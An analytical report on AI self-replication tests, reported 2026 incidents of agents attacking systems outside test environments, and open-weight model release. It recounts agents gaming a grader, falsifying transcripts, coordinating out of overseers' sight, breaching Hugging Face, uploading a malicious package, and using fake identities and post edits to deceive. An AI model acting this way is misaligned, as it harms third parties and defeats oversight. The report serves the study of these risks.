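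The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench is a set of tests that divides replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting weights out, installing a copy on new machines, and persisting there. This let the institute test hosted models on the parts without giving them their real weights. According to the summary in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when allowed ten attempts at each task. But RepliBench never required a model to do all the parts in sequence. Long tasks often fail because one step goes wrong, so a model could do well on most of the parts and still rarely complete a replication.

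Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested whether agents would copy themselves without being instructed to. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, they put agents based on 21 models in charge of a service on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines whose software can start and stop copies of a program on demand. The agent also ran as a program on the cluster. Each model attempted two tasks, ten times each.

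In one task, requests piled up and the agent had to reduce the load. Starting more copies of itself was a sensible response, so the team counted how often an agent started more than it needed. Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, did so in all ten trials and created 66 copies in total. Claude Sonnet 4 solved the problem every time with 20 copies and never started more than it needed. A test that recorded only whether the agents replicated would have given both models 100%.

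The team then repeated this task with four of the models and forbade them to use the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini replicated in two trials, down from nine. When the instructions added that failure would lead to a shutdown, it replicated in three. That difference of one trial in ten could easily be chance, but Zhang and colleagues see it as a worrying tendency to ignore constraints when survival is at stake. Their results table shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating completely under the ban, while Claude Sonnet 4 still replicated in every trial, again without creating more copies than it needed. This contradicts their discussion, where they write that the Claude models stopped completely.

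In the other task, the agent had to keep a service available while an automatic process kept shutting down copies of it. Adding copies to the original group didn't work, because the process soon removed them. The solution was to start a separate group that the process wasn't targeting, which the paper calls an "escape". Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in seven trials out of ten. Qwen2.5-72B never did, although it added copies to the original group in eight. The laboratory's 2026 report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, describes Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the most worrying case, because it created 90 copies over the ten trials and solved the problem in only two.

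"Escape" is a misleading name for this. The agent had instructions to keep the service running and the access it needed to start new groups, and nobody had tried to confine it to the original one. A human engineer with the same instructions might have done the same. The excess copies are better evidence of a problem, because the task didn't require them.

The open-weight and hosted models also made different kinds of copy. The open-weight models ran on the cluster. The Claude, GPT and Gemini models ran on their companies' servers, so each new copy was another instance of the agent's software calling the same remote model. Zhang and colleagues use the strict definition of self-replication, which includes the weights, so by their own standard the hosted models did not replicate.

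Official assessments of this evidence have been cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, concluded that models had shown such abilities only in rudimentary form in laboratories, and that the systems of the time could not combine them over long periods in the real world. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an October review of systems available up to mid-2025, rated the evidence for loss of control as weak because of flaws in the tests. It stressed that the tests had not shown the dangerous properties to be absent.

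### Breaking in and copying in a single run

The tests in 2025 gave agents access to the machine they would copy themselves to. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, instead had agents break into another machine and install a working model and scaffold there. Palisade ran more than 1,000 trials. It instructed the agents to do this, so the study measured whether they could replicate, not whether they were inclined to.

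The open-weight models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models couldn't do so, and installed a copy of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B instead. These are the results for the first machine:

| Model controlling the agent | Weights it had to copy | Successes, leaving out refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
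| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 of 25 (0%) | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

Palisade's headline figures leave out the runs in which a model refused the task. That is reasonable for measuring ability, but some models' figures would be much lower if refusals counted as failures. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and Qwen3.5-122B in 77 of 124. Refusals offer less protection with open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

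The success rate rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, to 81% with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Both companies have released stronger models since, so these scores probably understate what current agents can do.

The successful runs behind the 81% figure left behind a Qwen agent rather than a copy of Claude, so they were not self-replication. The Qwen agent would have to make the next copy with its own abilities, and Qwen's success rate in Palisade's trials was 19%. An escaped Claude agent that spread this way would therefore produce weaker agents, unless it could get its own weights out or keep calling Anthropic's servers unnoticed.

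Palisade also tested whether the copies could make further copies. On machines that Qwen3.5-122B agents had already taken over, the next copy succeeded in 9% of runs and the one after that in 6%, again excluding refusals. The targets were different each time, so the drop doesn't show that the copies were deteriorating. In a separate demonstration, Palisade gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. Without further human help, it copied itself to machines in the United States, then Finland, then India, taking 2 hours and 41 minutes in total. Under the pathway scheme, each step after the launch counts as unaided spread.

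Crawley and Tanaka's equation for agents that work alone, combined with Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate, gives a rough estimate of how fast defenders would have to remove agents. If each success adds one agent, the population grows unless defenders remove at least a third of the agents in every round. A copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies in one 2024 industry survey took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion.

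But this calculation holds only if the internet is full of machines like Palisade's targets, which were unusually easy to attack. Each had one simple weakness, no defences, and login details stored where the agent could find them. Palisade told the agent which machine to attack, and made sure that machine had a large enough graphics processor and enough storage (the files for Qwen3.5-122B alone take up about 119 gigabytes). Few machines on the internet have suitable processors, and Palisade thinks that finding ones that are also vulnerable would be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. Better hacking skills would help agents get past defences, but would not by themselves increase the number of machines with suitable processors.

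In some of the study's runs, most often with Claude Opus 4.6, the agent worked out on its own that the Qwen weights were available on the internet and downloaded them instead of transferring them from the first machine. An open-weight release thus makes things easier for agents that escape from somewhere else, since they can download a model when they arrive rather than bring one with them.

### Agents that people launch and agents that leave by themselves

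In 2024 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described "rogue replication" as a distinct kind of threat, in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. An agent could reach that position through release or escape, but its starting advantages would differ between the two. Even an agent with money would have to rent or buy processors, keep them running and stay hidden from anyone trying to remove it.

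*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* uses the term "AI worms", after the programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, for agents that people deploy to replicate. The person who launches one can choose an open-weight model, put the weights where the agent can reach them, tell it to spread, and pay for the first machine. This would be a release. Palisade puts the price of renting hardware for the smaller Qwen models at only one to two dollars an hour. Criminals and governments already use worms and might want a more adaptable kind.

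An agent that escapes from a laboratory does not have this help. If it runs on a hosted model, it must get the weights out, switch to a weaker open model, or depend on a host that may cut it off. The most capable models may also need specialised hardware that is hard to obtain unnoticed. Something must also lead the agent to replicate, whereas a human launcher can put this in its instructions.

Models have tried to copy themselves under particular conditions. In one 2024 experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given a chance to copy its weights out, it did so in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. But by December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even though scores on the relevant tasks had risen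 from 5% to 60% in two years. Palisade thinks this may change as companies train models to pursue longer-term goals, since an agent that is still running is more likely to finish its task. The replication tests can't confirm this prediction, because Palisade and Fudan told their agents to replicate.

On present evidence, a deliberately launched agent has a better chance of establishing itself than an escaped one, because someone can supply most of what an escaped agent lacks. This advantage could shrink as open models improve, because an escaped agent would lose less capability by switching to one and could run on less powerful hardware.

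Developers have given replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic once listed autonomous replication as an ability that would trigger stricter safeguards, but downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the triggers in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that no longer delays a release. These changes are harder to defend because replication scores have not stayed low.

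### Whether copies would evolve

If loose agents did persist, attempts to remove them might make the survivors harder to remove. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, researchers in biology and AI, raised this possibility in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people choose which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. They worry that AI development is drifting towards the ecosystem scenario.

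Their main argument is that if people try to stop AI systems from reproducing and sometimes fail, the systems that reproduce will be those best at getting round the controls, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They also think the history of domestic animals is falsely reassuring, because farmers bred cattle for traits such as milk, which did not affect people's ability to control them, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives their main recommendation, that people must keep "absolute and complete" centralised control of AI reproduction.

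The philosopher Maarten Boudry answered in the same journal in July, and at greater length in essays. He agrees that unsupervised evolution would be dangerous, as he and Simon Friederich wrote earlier in *The Selfish Machine*. But he thinks today's AI is domesticated rather than feral, because people still decide which systems to keep. Müller and his co-authors, for example, see the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents write modified versions of themselves, as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the programming tests that determine which versions survive.

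They also disagree about open models. The original paper argues that once weights are public, copying is easy and many different users shape which versions spread, which "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that thousands of medieval farmers were still breeding their crops even though they had no central plan. He thinks many breeders with different tastes make it less likely that AI systems will all become selfish. On this view, a criminal who trains a model for hacking is also a breeder, and the harm comes from the criminal's aims. This seems right as long as a person chooses each new version. It stops being true once somebody launches an agent that copies itself, and publishing weights makes that easier.

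The two sides would accept different evidence. Müller and his co-authors already see a warning sign in models' ability to deceive people and keep hidden behaviours after safety training, because breeders who can't see what they are selecting may lose control of it. Boudry would want evidence that deceptive agents reproduce more than honest ones over many generations and pass the trait on. He argues that selection currently works against deception, since companies retrain models they catch deceiving people.

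By Boudry's standard, Palisade's chain of copies is weak evidence. Each agent passed on the same weights, scaffold and prompt, so selection had no useful variation to act on, and the chain ended after three steps. However, an agent could pass on changes without retraining its model if it also copied its notes. An experiment in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* suggests how. The Shanghai laboratory let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents used a scaffold called OpenClaw, which lets an agent edit the file containing its basic instructions. Some agents rewrote the file, while others barely changed it.

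The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to agents based on other models, and tested them all on 30 attempts to hijack them with hidden instructions. Successful attacks on the weakest model fell from 16 to 10. So a trait that one agent acquires can pass to another in a text file. The trait here was a useful caution, probably because so many Moltbook posts were about security. The experiment didn't select for agents that spread well, but it shows that heritable variation can arise without new weights.

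Boudry's strongest historical example is the computer virus. Some viruses alter their own code to avoid detection, and defenders have spent decades in an arms race with them without a catastrophe. He expects the same with feral AI, especially if defenders have well-behaved AI to help them. The comparison is reasonable, although no virus so far could plan. He also admits that humans, a clever species, drove many large animals to extinction.

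Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, appeal to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that precaution can also cause harm, citing the deaths from air pollution that followed when countries rejected nuclear power. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that a regulator would need something to measure to settle the matter. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine the whole agentic system as well as the model inside it.

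Boudry disagrees with Müller and his co-authors less about policy than about theory. He expects that some AI will eventually go feral, by accident or because someone wants it to, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Müller and his co-authors go further and ask for complete central control over AI reproduction. That seems hard to reconcile with publishing weights at all, since anyone can then copy them without permission.

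## Reported escapes from AI test environments and deployments in 2026

Replication tests show what agents can do when researchers tell them to copy themselves. In 2026, several AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents had, during tests, attacked outside computers that nobody meant them to reach. Journalists often called these incidents escapes, but under the pathway scheme a case is an escape only if the agent itself gets out. Classifying a case therefore requires knowing where the agent was running as well as what it attacked.

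### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident began with ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit flaws in software. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and gave some of them enough budget to run for days. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, and OpenAI intended the agents to have no access to the internet or contact with one another.

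On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on what happened next. The same day, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

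Many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw the agent had to use could not give it the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for other ways to get a passing score. All the sandboxes got their software from one package service inside OpenAI, where agents noticed traces of one another. On the evening of 8 July, one agent created a folder on the service and used the folder's name to ask for help. Others found it and answered in the same way. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

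The agents soon worked out how the test generated its flags, which gave them the right answer to any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and they expected an automated grader to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the intended flaw. They then spent much of their effort trying to fool this grader. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others.

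The agents targeted Hugging Face because they thought records of other test runs stored there might reveal how the grader worked. OpenAI's reports describe the agents mainly as looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues think learning about the grader was the stronger motive, since many agents had already concluded that their tasks had no solution. Either way, the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, because OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how an agent had obtained its flag.

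The agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package service. On 10 July, one of them found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and posted them on the board. The next day, agents used these details, along with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to start running commands on its servers. About 700 agents took part. They ran code on 41 servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical or outside their task. A few agents refused to join, and some tried to stop others from moving private data.

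At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, but they do not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, when OpenAI had not yet noticed that its agents were responsible. Other agents were by then attacking OpenAI's own research systems, and an alert about that activity on 19 July led OpenAI to connect its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down everything running on that family of research models, but it found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

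This was an escape in the sense that the agents broke through the barriers OpenAI had set up to contain them, but they were still running at OpenAI. On Hugging Face's servers they had installed a small script that fetched new commands every five seconds and sent back the results. They had also taken over a program that another organisation was running on Modal, a cloud service, and used it as a base. The agents could do damage on these outside systems, but shutting them down at OpenAI would have stopped them.

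The independent investigation had several limits. The three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards, set up by agents in May, and most of the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had requested. The questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the researchers state that they disclosed any redaction important to their conclusions. They could not run the research model themselves.

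The evidence was also far too much for three people to read. It included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The researchers caught these agents making errors and could not rule out that they had lied. The attacking agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently to test, on a small scale, a method for fooling the grader. Wijk and colleagues say in a footnote that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of their judgments in drafting, but that they stand by their findings. The main sequence of events is fairly well established, more so than the agents' motives, because OpenAI and the investigators largely agree on it and Hugging Face had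 independently detected the intrusion.

### Incidents in which the connection was already open

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, across six of the runs, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. All six runs used test environments from Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so Claude could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

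In the first incident, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack happened to share its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it recognised that the system was real but did not stop for that reason. In another incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

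In the remaining incident, the simulation's setup instructions for new employees included installing a Python package that did not exist. Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public registry where most programmers get Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to scan them for malware. Claude collected login details from that scanner and used them to get further into the company's systems.

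The package contained no agent, so none of the 15 installations counts as an arrival. But if Claude had included enough in the package to start another agent, the people and programs installing it would have carried that agent to 15 systems within an hour, without Claude choosing any of them. The agent would then have counted as a contaminant under the pathway scheme.

Anthropic later revised its account. It found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It also scanned a wider set of about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In July the company had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, reasoning that the models had mistaken the real internet for part of the simulation. It now thinks it relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

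Its main evidence comes from rerunning the models from various points in the transcripts after editing the information they saw. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but generally continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had originally stopped on its own continued attacking in most reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck. Opus 4.7, by contrast, was much less likely to attack when the edits suggested that nobody had authorised the attack.

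Irregular's tests also caused incidents for other companies. According to Meta's statement in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a misconfiguration by Irregular gave a Meta model internet access, and the model exploited a flaw in an outside company's service. Meta also confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular blames "human oversight" for the matching name and confirms that the error affected several customers.

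*Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026), from EDRM, an organisation for specialists in electronic evidence, warns against treating the summer's disclosures as repeats of one escape. The warning is right about the Hugging Face incident, in which agents broke through a barrier. But Irregular's spokesperson described Meta's incident as exactly the same problem that Anthropic had already disclosed, so counting each company's announcement separately would exaggerate the number of independent failures.

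The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, including an attempt to get malware into an open-source project. The agent invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. When somebody challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless.

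The institute states that no agent escaped its sandbox, and this is also correct under the pathway scheme. The agents went beyond the intended scope of the exercise. The institute had told them which simulated networks they could attack, but not how they could use the internet. The institute's rate of ten runs in 122 is far higher than Anthropic's six in 141,006, but the two are hard to compare because the institute counted every unsanctioned action and all its runs had internet access, which many of Anthropic's probably lacked.

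Google disclosed its own case in September. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during testing. Kitson (2026), in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, who said the model guessed login details for websites "it thought were part of the test". Kitson writes that Gemini escaped, but Adkins describes a break-in in that remark. Unless Gemini also had to defeat a barrier to reach those websites, the case belongs with Irregular's.

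In the same month, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access. In response, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. This too crossed a boundary, but it was not by itself an escape, because a model can reach the internet without moving onto it.

A case from Australia is at the other end of the range. An AI assistant broke into a booking system on behalf of its user. It intruded on somebody else's computer but stayed under its operator's control, so it did not escape.

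| Case | Confinement intended | Boundary crossed | Copy left running outside | How control returned | Who noticed or disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | No internet access or contact between agents | OpenAI's barriers, then Hugging Face's | None reported, but control scripts ran on outside servers | Many runs stopped; Hugging Face locked out the rest; OpenAI later shut down the models | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
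| Anthropic's four incidents | No internet access | Outside organisations' systems, through an open connection | None reported, but a malicious package ran on 15 systems | The runs ended; PyPI removed the package | Anthropic, in a later review |
| OpenAI and Meta models at Irregular | No internet access | Outside organisations' systems, through an open connection | None reported | Irregular paused the tests | Irregular told OpenAI; the press reported Meta's case |
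| UK AI Security Institute | A sandbox with internet access; attacks only on simulated networks | The scope of the exercise | None reported, but files and accounts remained on GitHub | The institute stopped all runs within about an hour of the alert | The institute's security team |
| Google's Gemini | Unclear | Three companies' systems | None reported | Unclear | Google disclosed it |
| OpenAI research model, September | Restricted internet access | The limit on internet access | None reported | OpenAI paused training and evaluation | OpenAI disclosed it |
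| Australian assistant | None; it was working for its user | A booking system | None reported | The operator never lost it | Unclear |

### Whether any agent established itself

None of these agents is known to have established itself. The Hugging Face attack came closest because its agents took over outside machines, but they used those machines to search for information rather than to run more agents. The number of agents on the message board grew because agents kept finding it and OpenAI kept launching new batches. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, by contrast, a population grows because its own successes provide the resources for new members.

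The attacking agents did not meet the definition of an uncontrolled agent either, since OpenAI could shut them down. However, OpenAI did not know it needed to, and the alert that led it to the agents came eleven days after they returned to the internet on 8 July. That delay is close to the median of ten days that companies in the 2024 survey took to detect an intrusion. Being able to stop an agent offers little protection before anyone notices it. An agent with the same access and a reason to copy itself would have had those eleven days to look for somewhere else to run.

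Some of what the agents made outlasted them, so removing an agent did not always stop later agents from using what it had left. OpenAI rebuilt the package service on 6 July, which erased the earlier message board, but agents had a new one running two days later. OpenAI notes that it had trained the research model while agents were using the earlier board, so the model may have learned the habit. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found keys and code that the first attackers had left on the service and used them to regain administrator access. On a smaller scale, one of the UK institute's agents left instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and later agents found and followed them.

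The record probably understates how often agents reach outside systems. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic found the intrusions only because another company's disclosure prompted it to look. But nearly all the known cases come from hacking tests in which the testers had switched off the usual safeguards, so rates from these tests are a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT.

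### Negligence and the word "escape"

Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, and other critics object that the word "escape" hides ordinary engineering negligence. Ahmed (2026) similarly argues in *‘Going rogue’* that people will hold companies less responsible for agents they regard as autonomous. He quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth as saying that Anthropic's agents had only done what humans told them to do. The testers, Irregular and the UK institute, also dislike the word, but for a different reason. Both denied that a sandbox escape had occurred, and their denials make the incidents sound less alarming.

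Plenty of evidence points to negligence in the Hugging Face case. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. Agents first reached the internet through the package service on 26 May, and an internal team noticed at about the same time. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the service as a message board, and they advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July agents overloaded the service and it failed. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

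OpenAI already used software to monitor agents' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos recalls calling the breach more of a containment story than an attacker story, and this evidence supports that view.

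But negligence doesn't explain everything, because most programs with an open internet connection do not look for companies to attack. The OpenAI agents found flaws unknown to the package service's makers, and continued after writing that their actions were out of scope. Seth's description fits Opus 4.7 fairly well, since that model had instructions to attack a company of that name and became more cautious when it found signs that it lacked permission. The description fits Mythos 5 less well, because in Anthropic's reruns that model continued as the evidence of real harm became clearer.

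The biological category of escape already includes animals that get out because their keepers were careless, such as poorly fenced livestock, and the importer remains responsible for them. Khlaaf's objection is therefore stronger against the everyday word "escape", which suggests an ingenious prisoner, than against the biological category.

The objection does expose a gap in the scheme, which doesn't record the state of the barrier. OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, Anthropic and Irregular each failed to notice that theirs was missing, and the UK institute had decided not to put one between its agents and the internet. An inspector at a fur farm would treat a chewed fence, an open gate and an unfenced field as different faults, even if mink escaped in all three cases. An incident report on an AI agent could record the state of the barrier in one extra line.

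Irregular's incidents also involved two companies, one that supplied the model and one that built the test environment. Kate Crawford, a researcher quoted by Ahmed, describes a "shell game" in which designers, deployers and customers can each blame somebody else. Identifying the importer does not settle who is at fault in a case like this. Anthropic has said that it will approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

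## What has followed the open release of agentic models

OpenAI eventually stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face by shutting down the models they ran on. A developer that has published a model's weights can't shut down the copies, because they run on other people's machines. In that respect, publishing weights is like releasing a species into the wild. Whether it also leads to uncontrolled agents depends on what people do with the copies.

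### Three acts that share a name

People use "release" for three acts. A developer can publish a model's weights, as Alibaba does with its Qwen models. A programmer can publish a scaffold, such as OpenClaw or Hermes Agent. Both are popular open-source scaffolds that contain no model of their own, and *Autonomous AI agent frameworks evolve rapidly* notes that they also work with closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Somebody can also launch an agent and leave it to run unattended.

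ChaosGPT, launched in April 2023, was an early and mostly comic example of a deliberately released agent. An anonymous user connected Auto-GPT, an open-source scaffold, to a model on OpenAI's servers, gave it goals that included destroying humanity, and set it to run without asking for approval. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted threats on Twitter, which suspended its account. The model's weights stayed with OpenAI, which could have cut the agent off at any time.

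| Act | What it lets other people do | What an agent still needs | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Run and alter the model without a host | A scaffold, a machine and a task | Nobody, once others have copies |
| Publishing a scaffold | Turn a suitable model into an agent | A model, a machine and a task | Nobody, though the host of a closed model can refuse its requests |
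| Launching an unattended agent | Nothing new | Continued money or access | The launcher, if they kept a switch, or whoever hosts the machine or the model |

### From download to working agent

A developer usually publishes a model's weights by uploading them to a repository such as Hugging Face. Anyone can then download them, often without paying or signing anything. Other people soon upload their own copies, some compressed to fit smaller machines, and cloud companies rent out access to the model.

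Users then fine-tune the model, training it further on their own examples, and many publish the result under a new name. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face. A derivative's origin may not be obvious. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model, Composer 2, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

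Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Published weights come without a host's controls, which leaves mainly the model's trained refusals, and fine-tuning can undo these cheaply. Bot Mutiny reports that an estimated $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer, from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. Whoever does this can post the altered model for others to use without paying for the work again. Some open models follow malicious instructions more readily even before they are altered. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that agents based on models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, are 12 times more likely to do so than American ones.

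The last step is to connect the model to a scaffold. *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* describes how Hermes writes new instruction files for itself as it works. OpenClaw's instructions are also plain text files. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that the scaffold wakes an agent about every 30 minutes, even if no one has messaged it.

Recalling an openly released model could fail because the developer can delete its own download page but has no list of everyone with a copy. If it publishes a safer version, copies of the old one keep working, whereas a company that hosts a model can replace it for every customer at once. An altered copy inside another product may also carry no sign of where it came from.

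Published models become obsolete, unlike most species in the wild. The weights of a 2023 model are still available, but a criminal would have little reason to choose them over a newer model, and defenders have had years to prepare. So although publication is permanent, the extra danger from any one model probably declines.

### How far open models have spread

Bot Mutiny reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading repository over a year. An article on the Luong paper, reposted by longform.social, reports that Chinese laboratories made seven of the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face in November and December 2025. Download counts are only a rough measure of how much a model is used, because an automated system may fetch the same files every time it restarts, while a company may download a model once and run it on a thousand machines.

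Furze's *Rogue AI* gives a range of about four to nine months for how far open models trail closed ones. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026) cites a January estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. That comparison is relevant because the leading open models are mostly Chinese.

The gap may be smaller in hacking. In a joint report on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) describe an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks on its own about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees' Republican chairmen conclude that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in this field. Their own example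 is a gap of five months, so the lag may not have changed much. But the example does mean that withholding Mythos Preview kept a similar ability from the public for only about five months.

A model's abilities may also spread when its weights stay closed. A developer can train its own model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. In a September advisory, three American security agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had distilled American models on an industrial scale. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the advisory, the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation.

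### American companies and the House report

The chairmen opened their investigation in April 2026 and used three companies as case studies. Airbnb runs adapted Qwen models on American infrastructure. One is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, the delivery company, had spent at least $5,000 on running each of 25 Chinese model families. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. In the part of the report that Bot Mutiny read, the committees don't accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law.

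These companies are like the garden centre's customers, since they run the models on machines they or their suppliers control. Most legitimate commercial use is probably similar.

The chairmen worry mainly about dependence. They compare the models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think models would be harder to find than radio equipment, because people can rename them and build them into other products. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately for most other uses.

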